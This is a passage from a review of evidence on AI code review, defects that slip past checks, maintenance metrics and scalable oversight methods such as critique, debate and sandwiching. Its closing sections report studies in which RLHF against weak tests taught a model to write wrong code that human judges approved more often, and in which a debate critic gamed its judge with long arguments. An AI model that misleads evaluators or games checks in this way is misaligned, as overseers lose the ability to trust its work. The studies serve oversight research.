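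Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is not causal. They add that experts examined all the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. This conclusion is more relevant to whether AI can replace people on such changes, but it relies on the company's judgement after the fact.

### When two reviewers miss the same errors

A team could use several checks so that each catches some of what the others miss. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of defects. If their misses are independent, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, and only 16% escape. If they miss the same defects, the second finds nothing new and 40% escape. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because each catches 60% in both cases.

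Real AI reviewers can be far from independent of each other. In the Claude experiment, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, with 22 rejected by both.

| Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort | Wrong changes that both accept (of 55) |
|---|---|
| If their misses were unrelated | About 13 (24%) |
| Actual result | 21 (38%) |
| If Haiku caught nothing that Opus missed | 26 (47%) |

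Adding Haiku caught 5 more wrong changes, whereas an independent reviewer with the same catch rate would have caught about 13 more. Some of the overlap in what the reviewers missed may come from doubtful labels, since two good reviewers would both accept a change that the stricter tests had wrongly failed.

A larger test found the same problem in AI agents that search existing code for bugs. For *PROBE* (2026), Paina, Müller and colleagues had agents based on ten models search copies of 20 public software projects from January 2025. The researchers identified 2,457 bugs in these copies that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Paina and Müller work at LogicStar.ai, which develops AI tools for software maintenance.

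This test differs from reviewing a pull request because the agents had to search whole projects without a particular change to examine. But all of these bugs had already passed the projects' own checks, so the test measures how well AI finds what earlier checks missed. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort had the highest recall, at 20.8%. No model's precision exceeded 8.1%.

The 8.1% precision measures how often the agents' reports matched the maintainers' fixes, so it is a poor measure of how many reports were correct. It was low mainly because the agents found real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed. A panel of AI models judged 84% of the unmatched reports to be valid. The researchers graded 180 reports themselves and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both could decide.

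The agents and the maintainers also tended to find different kinds of bugs. Wrong calculations or comparisons made up about 19% of the agents' reports but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Failures to handle a supported type of input made up 8% of the agents' reports and 18% of the fixes. In an online shop, for example, an agent might be more likely to notice that a wrong comparison ends a discount a day early, while the maintainers might be more likely to discover that the discount box rejects gift cards.

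Running an agent again helped much less than it would have if each run missed bugs independently. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 model found an average of 15.9% of the maintainers' bugs per run. Five runs together found 26.7%, while five independent runs at that rate would have found about 58%.

Using a different model did not remove the problem, because models tended to miss the same bugs. Other models found a bug 87% of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna had found it in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of the time when Luna had never found it.

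A person is more likely to have different blind spots, especially if they use the software as well as read its code. Compared with the bugs that the agents found, the bugs that maintainers fixed were more than twice as likely to appear only in a particular computing environment and about five times as likely to require someone to look at the output. But a human reviewer who starts from the AI's comments may lose much of that advantage by searching mainly where the AI did, as developers tended to do in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

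## Defects and maintenance problems in the finished software

Some defects get past the author, the human reviewer and the AI reviewer. Nobody knows how many, so researchers count the traces these defects leave later. Each kind of trace reveals only certain defects, and some traces take years to appear.

### Five ways to count what got through

A revert undoes a merged change, while a follow-up fix repairs it. Companies also track the change failure rate, which is the share of releases that need an urgent repair or a return to the previous version. Static analysis tools inspect code without running it and warn about patterns that often cause bugs, security flaws or maintenance trouble. People who find vulnerabilities may also report them to the software's maintainers or to a public database.

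| Measure | What it misses | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Defects that nobody notices or that developers repair with new code | Hours to weeks |
| Follow-up fixes | Repairs that nobody links to the original change | Days to years |
| Failed releases | Faults that don't disrupt the service | Minutes to days |
| Static-analysis warnings | Tidy code that does the wrong thing | None |
| Reported vulnerabilities | Flaws that nobody has looked for or that the finder keeps secret | Months to years |

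Suppose the time-zone error in the online shop's discount check reaches customers, and some of them lose their discount early. The shop keeps running, so the release doesn't fail. Static analysis doesn't flag the date comparison, and attackers can't exploit it. A few customers complain, and support staff refund the difference. Months later, a developer corrects the time zone while working on something else. Only someone who traced that line back to its origin would count the defect.

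Vulnerabilities can stay hidden even in widely used code. The Heartbleed flaw was in released versions of OpenSSL, an encryption library, for about two years before its disclosure in 2014, so a study that followed the code for six months after its release would have missed it.

### Cursor in open-source projects

Researchers can collect static-analysis warnings as soon as code is written, which makes the warnings convenient for studying a new tool. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) used them to study Cursor, the editor that most developers in METR's first trial chose. They searched GitHub for files that give Cursor standing instructions, and assumed that a project adopted Cursor on the date of its first such file. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

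The researchers matched the projects that visibly adopted Cursor with 1,380 that never did. The matched projects used the same main programming language and were similar in age and in activity over the preceding months. The researchers then used a staggered difference-in-differences design to compare monthly changes up to August 2025.

The gain in speed was large but brief. In the first month, adopters added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as expected without Cursor, and their commits rose by 55%. In the second month, commits were up by 14.5%. After that, neither measure was significantly higher than expected. The table gives averages over the whole period after adoption, with approximate intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

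| Outcome | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added | +28.6% | +4% to +58% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% |

The complexity score adds up, across the whole project, features that make code hard to follow, such as conditions inside other conditions. The increases in complexity and warnings lasted, unlike the gain in speed.

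Much of the increase in warnings seems to come from having more code. In a second statistical model, which accounts for the growth of each codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. The two models are hard to reconcile, because the paper also lists lines of code among the controls in its main comparison. Its discussion gives another figure for the increase in complexity, about 25%. The conclusion that complexity rose is therefore safer than any one estimate of how much.

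If warnings increased only in proportion to the amount of code, Cursor did not make the average line worse. But developers on a project with 30% more warnings still have 30% more to check, and some will be false alarms.

Extra complexity may also slow later work. He, Miller and colleagues estimate that a 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added in the following month by about a fifth. Complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel Cursor's boost to output, so they doubt that it fully explains why the gain disappeared. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's instruction files.

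Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited those files also wrote most of the code. This makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increases, but an unmeasured difference, such as a team's decision to build a prototype quickly, could still explain part of them. Projects in both groups may have used ChatGPT or Copilot without leaving a trace, so the estimates measure the effect of adding Cursor to the tools developers already had.

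Many of these projects probably had little peer review. The median project had three contributors, and at least a quarter had no more than one. Over a project's whole history, the median number of pull requests was 18 and the median number of commits was 209, so much of the code probably never went through a pull request. The results are therefore better evidence about code that only its author has checked than about code that a colleague has reviewed.

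### New developers working on AI-assisted code

Warnings and complexity matter mainly if they make software harder to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking developers to extend code that someone else had written with or without AI. They registered their plan in advance, and 95% of the 151 participants were professional developers.

In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Those with AI, who mostly used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, took 30.7% less time at the median. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new developer one of these solutions to extend without AI, and 75 of them finished.

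| Result in the second phase | Built on AI-assisted code (40 people) | Built on other code (35 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 min | 173 min | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

CodeHealth scores how easy code is to understand and change, and test coverage is the share of the code that automated tests run. None of the differences is statistically significant, so the experiment found no clear evidence that AI use made the code harder to maintain. A separate analysis found a small CodeHealth improvement of 0.10 points when the first developer habitually used AI.

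The experiment could still have missed a fairly large penalty. When the original code came from habitual AI users, the next developer took an estimated 12% less time, but the interval ran from 45% less to 32% more. Borg and colleagues had planned for at least 128 people in the second phase, enough to detect a medium-sized effect of half a standard deviation. With 75, they could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more.

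Random assignment made the two groups of second-phase developers comparable, but the developers who wrote the original code were not randomly assigned. The researchers gave AI to those who preferred working with it. If these developers were more skilled, that could have hidden a disadvantage of AI-assisted code. However, the AI group also included slightly more Java beginners, which would tend to make AI-assisted code look worse.

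The time measurements are also rough, because about half the participants took breaks and many later estimated how long they had worked. Borg works at CodeScene, which makes CodeHealth.

### What the two designs can detect

Borg and colleagues could detect problems that affect the next developer immediately, such as a confusing structure. They could not measure how often AI use leads to broken programs, because they excluded solutions that failed the acceptance tests. They also could not detect problems that build up over months, because they studied only a single round of changes. The Cursor study could show such a build-up, but not whether anyone had trouble with the code or whether it failed in use.

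The studies also summarise code differently. He, Miller and colleagues measured totals, whereas CodeHealth is an average across files. If a program grows from 10,000 lines to 14,000 and the new code is as complex as the old, its total complexity rises by 40% while the average per line stays the same. Both studies could therefore be right if AI mainly adds more code of ordinary quality.

In the recipe experiment, one participant used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application that had about 2,500, and the result had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first phase. No participant without AI added more than 660 lines. A developer who took over the larger program would find the files tidy but would have about five times as much code to understand as in the original. Such large additions were rare, though, and the median AI user added fewer lines than the median participant without AI (123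 compared with 166).

The tools may also explain part of the difference. Most participants in the recipe experiment used completion or chat in late 2024, while many projects in the Cursor study adopted Cursor as it was becoming an agent that could edit several files at once. Coding agents have improved since then, so neither study is a good guide to how much extra complexity current tools produce.

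### Throughput and failed releases

DORA, a research programme at Google, asks in its annual survey whether software fails once people use it, which warnings and CodeHealth don't measure. The survey measures throughput, which is how many changes a team delivers and how quickly, and instability, which reflects how often releases go wrong.

*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) summarises survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, 90% of whom used AI at work. Greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, unlike in the 2024 survey, but also with less stable releases. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that the link with instability was also present in 2024.

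Harvey and DeBellis argue that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses. A team with strong automated tests and quick feedback can handle more changes, while one that relies on slow manual steps will let more problems through. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

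The explanation is plausible, but a survey like this can't establish it. Teams under pressure to release quickly may adopt AI sooner and also test less, in which case AI would not be the cause. The answers also depend on what respondents know and remember about their own releases. According to InfoQ (2026), DORA's 2025 research linked AI to both better code quality and more instability. Both findings could be true if the average change improves but there are too many changes for testing and release procedures to handle. Respondents may also have overrated the code. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the instability.

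DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) draws on this survey to help companies estimate their returns from AI. It warns of a temporary dip in productivity, partly because developers have to review more code and don't fully trust it. InfoQ reports that the sample calculator raises the change failure rate from 5% to 6% after an imaginary company adopts AI, which costs the company $344,000 in downtime. These numbers are planning assumptions, not evidence that AI increases failures by a fifth.

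### Tracing bugs back to AI-written code

A more direct approach is to start from known bugs and check whether AI wrote the code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied software meant to recognise AI-written text to a collection of human-labelled bugs. The software flagged as probably AI-written 10.79% of the bugs from the US government's National Vulnerability Database and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs unexpected input to try to make them crash.

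Those percentages mean little unless we know what share of the code AI wrote. If AI wrote 20% of the code and 10.79% of the bugs, its code would have about half as many bugs per line as human code. If it wrote only 5% of the code, its code would have more than twice as many.

The detector may also misidentify who wrote the code. Ji and colleagues had no record of the true authors, and a detector that mistakenly flags one in ten pieces of human code could produce a figure near 10% even if AI wrote none of the bugs. In the eight active projects they examined, the share of code flagged as AI-written fell between 2021 and 2025, while AI use was rising quickly. Those projects may have been unusual, but the detector may also have become worse at recognising the output of newer models.

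*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) avoids this guesswork by using commits whose records name the AI tool that wrote them. It covers Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in more than 6,000 GitHub repositories. It compares the code before and after each commit to find the problems that AI introduced or fixed, then checks whether each introduced problem remains in the latest version.

This method can reveal problems that developers repaired without reverting the original change. It omits AI-written code that nobody labelled, so the results could be misleading if people who label their AI code also check it more carefully. Developers may also have seen a warning and decided it was harmless, so a problem that remains was not necessarily missed. To find out whether AI-written code causes more lasting problems than human code, researchers would have to trace similar human commits in the same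 way.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the revert rate did not rise even though a smaller share of changes received detailed human review. This might mean that the remaining checks were good enough. But escaped defects affect the revert rate only after two further steps:

*reverts per change = escaped defects per change × share discovered so far × share of discovered defects that lead to a revert*

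The formula assumes that each revert responds to one defect. In each invented case below, a company has 100 changes and two reverts. The checks include all checking done before release.

| Invented case | Defects before checks | Share missed by checks | Escaped defects | Discovered so far | Discovered defects that lead to a revert | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, or with equally good checks | 50 | 20% | 10 | 50% | 40% | 2 |
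| Cleaner code, weaker checks | 25 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 40% | 2 |
| Weaker checks, slower discovery | 50 | 40% | 20 | 25% | 40% | 2 |
| Weaker checks, more repairs | 50 | 40% | 20 | 50% | 20% | 2 |

Some evidence suggests that AI can produce cleaner code than humans. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to programming problems with human ones. Static analysis found fewer bugs in GPT-4o's code overall, though its answers to the hardest problems sometimes had structural faults that the human code lacked.

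However, the human solutions passed the problems' tests most often. A program can do better in static analysis and still give the wrong answer. The problems were also short and self-contained, unlike changes to a company's product.

Code with fewer defects protects customers as well as better checking does, as long as the number of defects stays low. In the second row of the table, 10 defects escape, as before, but the checks miss twice as large a share. If the company later switched to a worse model, or gave the same model harder work, and the number of defects returned to 50, 20 would escape. The company could not have seen from the flat revert rate that it had come to depend on the quality of the AI's code.

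Developers may also take a long time to discover bugs. In the test of bug-finding agents described earlier, maintainers took up to 18 months to fix the bugs that the researchers counted. A bug in a feature that few customers use may take even longer. A company that adopted AI six months ago can't yet know how many such bugs it has released.

Developers may also prefer to repair a defect rather than revert the change that caused it. If three later changes depend on the faulty one, reverting it could break all of them. An AI tool can make repairs easier to write, which would reduce the revert rate even if just as many defects reached the finished software. Users sometimes work around a defect themselves, for example by restarting the program or avoiding the broken feature.

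The revert rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity as the number of code changes grew. When undoing a change becomes easier, engineers may do it at the first sign of trouble. More reverts would then reflect faster reactions rather than more problems missed in review.

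To tell these explanations apart, a company could follow each change for a year or more and count repairs by anyone, not just the change's author. That would reveal many of the defects in the last two rows of the table, but it would not distinguish the first two rows, because the same number of defects escapes in both. To distinguish those, the company would have to plant known defects before the checks.

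### What a rise in bugs can mean

The simplest explanation for a rise in bugs is that there is more software. InfoQ reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled. Growth like that could double the number of defects that get past the checks, even if the checks were as accurate as before.

Faros, which sells software for managing AI coding, provides some of the few large-scale figures on bugs and incidents, with data covering 22,000 developers. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that, in its 2026 data, bugs per developer rose 54% and completed epics per developer rose 66.2%. If both figures describe the same developers over the same period, bugs per epic fell by about 7%. This doesn't prove that quality improved, since AI may have led teams to define smaller epics, but it shows that the conclusion depends on whether bugs are measured per developer or per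 epic.

Faros also reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level. A larger number of pull requests can't directly explain this, because the figure is a rate. Longer pull requests could explain part of it. At the company that told its engineers to double their output, the median pull request grew about 74% longer. If incidents were proportional to length, incidents per pull request would rise by a similar amount, which would leave most of the increase that Faros reports unexplained.

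Weaker checks, worse code or overloaded release systems may explain the rest, and companies may also have begun to record smaller incidents. Faros has a commercial interest in convincing companies that AI coding needs closer management. Its comparison also lacks the random assignment or matched control group that would help to identify a cause.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a different stage. The October 2026 article, published in the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells automated testing, covers more than 22 million automated workflows from August. The success rate on main branches, the shared versions of the code into which changes are merged, had recovered from a five-year low, and teams were fixing failures there sooner.

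Fewer failures on the main branch could mean that earlier checks had improved, because these failures often expose problems that those checks missed. But tests on the main branch can't expose defects they weren't written to detect, so the figures showing the recovery and the increase in incidents that Faros reports could both be accurate.

Counts of reported vulnerabilities are also hard to interpret because AI helps people search for them. In the bug-finding test, agents reported many apparently valid bugs that maintainers had not fixed. A project that starts using such agents could report more vulnerabilities even if its new code is safer than before, because some of the flaws may be in code that people wrote before they had AI tools. To learn whether current checks are failing, researchers should group vulnerabilities by when the faulty code was written, not by when someone reported them.

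## What the findings mean for scalable oversight

Most people in these studies checked AI-written code with the habits and tools they already used at work. Proposals for scalable oversight would replace these with procedures designed for checking AI's work. These proposals depend on assumptions about how people do that checking, and the coding studies provide evidence on at least five of those assumptions.

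### Critique, debate and sandwiching

In critique, one AI produces an answer, another points out possible faults, and a person decides. CriticGPT worked this way. For the online shop, a critic might write that a discount code valid until midnight will stop working at 4 p.m. in California because the program uses London time. The developer can then test that one claim instead of searching every line for faults.

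In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge. Each is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If one system argued that the shop's fix was correct, the other could win by pointing out the time zone. The method works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones and the judge can tell which objections are sound.

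Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. A developer who asks a coding agent to justify its own change is therefore using something like consultancy. The match is imperfect because researchers often make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, while a coding agent usually tries to be right.

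Bowman and colleagues adopted sandwiching, a test design that Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts decide when the model's output is reliable enough for the experts to grade. If the non-experts were wrong, the researchers revise the oversight method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because there may be no expert who can grade a future system's output.

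Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people chatted with a model while answering difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Who answered | Specialised exam questions | Questions about a long story, with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% correct | 49% correct |
| Model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

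People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants cross-examined the model, for example by restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed. But the figures for people come from only four participants per task, after the researchers excluded one on each task who had beaten the model without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which an overseer of a superhuman system could not do.

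In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to websites built by AI. Their system asks a non-expert a series of small questions about what the site should do, and the user can reply "don't know" or "don't care". The AI then writes a list of requirements. With GPT-5, the list covered 67% of what the user wanted, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. Another AI played the user in most of the tests, so the results are weak evidence about people. Still, a procedure like this could settle the shop's time zone before anyone had code to review.

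### Overseers weaker than the AI they supervise

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a game between a weaker AI and a stronger one, and rates their general ability on a scale like the one used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about back doors hidden in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further as the supervised system became stronger. The numbers depend on the rules of each game, but the large differences between games suggest that the choice of oversight method matters.

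*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge ruled on it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, including one of the three pairings that worked on code. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

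Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tests the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to show that this holds generally. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit at lower cost.

The best recent result for human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The experiments had 507 participants and covered little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The starting accuracy was low by design, because the researchers had arranged for roughly half the judges to begin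 with a false belief about the topic. Judges chose between only two answers, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Debate had mixed effects on AI judges and made some less accurate.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, listed the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation" as a reason for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the same idea a common theme of scalable oversight. Critique depends on this idea directly. Debate needs a weaker version, in which a person may find checking hard alone but easy once an opponent has pointed out the fault.

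Rejecting a change can be much easier than approving one. If a fix is supposed to stop a shop's program from accepting expired discount codes, a reviewer can reject it after finding one expired code that still works. But if the reviewer tries one expired code and the program refuses it, they have checked only one case. To approve the fix safely, they have to think of the other cases, including time zones, and that takes much of the knowledge needed to write the code.

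In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, developers who checked code written by the AI tool did as badly on SQL injection as those who wrote their own, which suggests that both tasks required knowledge the developers lacked. This evidence is direct, but it may not extend to faults that show up when the program runs.

It is harder to establish whether checking code takes less time than writing it. METR's first trial recorded how long developers spent checking but not how many defects they left in the code. None of the coding studies timed the same people writing and checking the same code to the same standard, so the evidence on time is only suggestive.

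AI models seem able to recognise some of the faults in code they write. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers gave models 89 pieces of vulnerable code that they had written, and the models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Every piece was vulnerable, so a model that labelled all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

The advantage may also be smaller when there is no fact to check against. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared three AI reviewers with people who had reviewed instruction files for coding agents. The AI reviewers raised 5% to 7% of the human concerns about problems such as outdated facts and broken commands, but at most 2.2% of those about whether an instruction should exist. The human concerns that all three AI reviewers missed were often useful, and the file's author acted on 71% of those with a recorded outcome.

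### Whether overseers know when they may be wrong

Sandwiching requires non-experts to decide for themselves when the model's work is good enough. If they can't tell when their judgement is unreliable, they will stop too early. Other methods send a case to a second reviewer only if the first has doubts, so they miss faulty answers that the first reviewer doesn't question.

Security experiments provide direct evidence against this assumption. Perry and colleagues found that people with an assistant usually wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. Naiakshina and colleagues warned developers about bad advice, but many still accepted it confidently. The Gemini study also found overconfidence among people working without AI, so the assistant is not always the cause. METR's finding that developers misjudged their speed is much less relevant, because it concerns a different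 judgement.

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the effect of AI help on confidence depended on the task. On the exam questions, AI help raised average confidence from 54% to 80% and accuracy from 57% to 75%, so people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. On the story questions, confidence with the model was 75% and accuracy was 77%. But when the participants' combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the story questions.

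Researchers can correct for overconfidence once they have measured it. If verdicts given with 99% confidence are right 81% of the time, researchers can treat those verdicts as 81% reliable and send more of them for a second check. Carro and colleagues found that people's most confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable than the rest, so confidence can help sort verdicts by reliability even when it is too high. But researchers need cases with known answers to measure overconfidence, and the correction may stop working when they switch to a model whose mistakes look different.

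### Whether attention can keep pace

Maja Trębacz of OpenAI includes this assumption in the definition of the problem. In a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz describes scalable oversight as ensuring that people's ability to verify code grows as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. In an article with the same title, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that the volume of AI-written code "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight".

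Company records provide direct evidence that ordinary review can fall behind, at the company that told its engineers to double their output and at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

More reviewers would not necessarily solve the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's capacity for oversight, such as staff and monitoring tools, from the oversight it achieves, which can fall short of that capacity because of cost or negligence. For example, a company with a target for merged pull requests might hire ten more reviewers and still encourage them to approve changes quickly.

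However, most proposals don't require a person to read everything. Trębacz says that OpenAI has AI review all of its internal pull requests, but also warns that developers may over-rely on these reviews. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes theoretical versions of debate that need only a few human judgements to catch a false claim, though their guarantees assume that people carry out each check correctly.

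People can also check a sample. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 changes a month and 5% of them contain a serious fault. Experts who examine 400 at random and recognise every fault would find about 20 faulty changes, and could estimate that between 3% and 7% of all the changes are faulty. That could be enough to decide whether to keep using the agent, or to train a better one. But checking a sample wouldn't protect the shop's customers, because about 480 of the other 9,600 changes would still be faulty.

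A workplace reviewer is supposed to stop every defect, but an overseer who trains or evaluates a model may only need to judge a sample accurately. The coding findings are therefore strong evidence against methods that need a person to approve every change, but much weaker evidence against sampling.

### Whether AI help improves human verdicts

Critique, debate and the chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues are all based on the assumption that AI help makes people more accurate. Two experiments with AI reviewers tested this directly. In one, CriticGPT helped contractors find more of the serious problems. In the other, by Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4's reviews did not help developers find more of the planted issues.

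The condition proposed by Elasky and colleagues fits both results, because CriticGPT was better at finding faults than the people it advised and GPT-4 was not. But Elasky and colleagues tested only AI judges, so the condition remains a plausible explanation for the results with human judges.

Even a strong AI adviser is sometimes wrong, and people need to notice when it is. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 low-confidence questions, where human judgement matters most. The more effective of two kinds of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, also describes how hard it is to help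 people who can see answers from an AI that is usually but not always right.

Changing what the AI shows can reduce this problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI-written answers. They over-relied on an assistant that showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In code review, a comparable tool could show the developer an input that makes the program fail and leave the verdict to them.

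Results with AI reviewers give another reason to separate comments from verdicts. In 163 of the 290 cases where Claude models approved a wrong Django change, Shen and colleagues found that the models had named a specific concern about how the code worked. In another 106, the models had raised no concern, so a person reading their comments would have had no warning. Adding more models does not guarantee a warning either. In *When Does a Second Model Help* (2026), the combined comments of the AI reviewers matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

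### Whether missed errors surface and lead to correction

In the same article, Leike lists the chance to iterate, and so to correct mistakes, as one reason for optimism. Sandwiching experiments provide that chance because experts identify the non-experts' mistakes before those mistakes can do harm. A company that releases code after a quick review relies on a less reliable check, since it needs customers, colleagues or security researchers to eventually find what the reviewer missed.

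Heartbleed and the bugs in the PROBE test show directly that some errors are found late. But records of found errors can't show what share of errors is never found, or whether finding one improves later checking. For example, a developer may fix the shop's time zone error without anyone asking why the reviewer missed it.

In AI training, a missed error can also lead to more errors of the same kind. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that a judge approves. Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A careless approval in training could affect everything the model later writes, whereas one in an ordinary company leaves a defect in a single product.

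### When training selects errors that people miss

Most of the faulty code in these studies contained accidental errors or faults that researchers had chosen. Even in the poisoned-assistant experiment, nobody had repeatedly revised the dangerous suggestions to make people more likely to accept them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make a model's errors more acceptable in this way. It rewards the model for outputs that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly, so the model may learn to make its errors harder to see.

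Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a small coding model. They had too few human ratings of code to train on, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest of the available tests. Each problem had 34 tests on average. They chose this substitute because people who judged programs in a pilot wrote only about 2.4 simple tests for each one.

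Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it and write their own tests. The training barely improved the programs, but the students approved them more often. The share of wrong verdicts rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of programs that students approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

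The students put at least as much effort into checking the programs from the trained model, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the wrong programs often passed all the tests the students wrote. They were also harder to read, which pushed the students to rely on those tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model was trained, although with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

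When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing every test, its programs improved and the students' false approvals rose much less. The problem therefore came mainly from rewarding the model for passing a weak check.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how realistic the study was. They focused on a second task, in which the model answered questions about stories that the training software had cut so short that most questions were impossible to answer. When they fixed this and switched to a newer model, training made the answers more accurate instead of merely more convincing. They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges.

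The critics' objections are weaker for code. The training software had cut about a third of the programming problems short and limited the length of the model's answers, which may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read. But in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect on code. In a reply included in that version, Wen and colleagues say that training software commonly makes such cuts and that real judges also lack the time to check long texts. The coding result is still reasonable evidence that training against a weak check can produce errors that people miss, but it doesn't show how often this happens with current models.

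Debate might counter this by training a critic to expose such errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

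The critic could also mislead the judge. In early experiments, the judge favoured long arguments, so the critic's arguments grew longer and it won almost every time. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room for explanation.

Human judges can be swayed too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories. When one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or a prominent opening claim, verdicts shifted towards it by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The average effect of these tricks may be smaller, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge.

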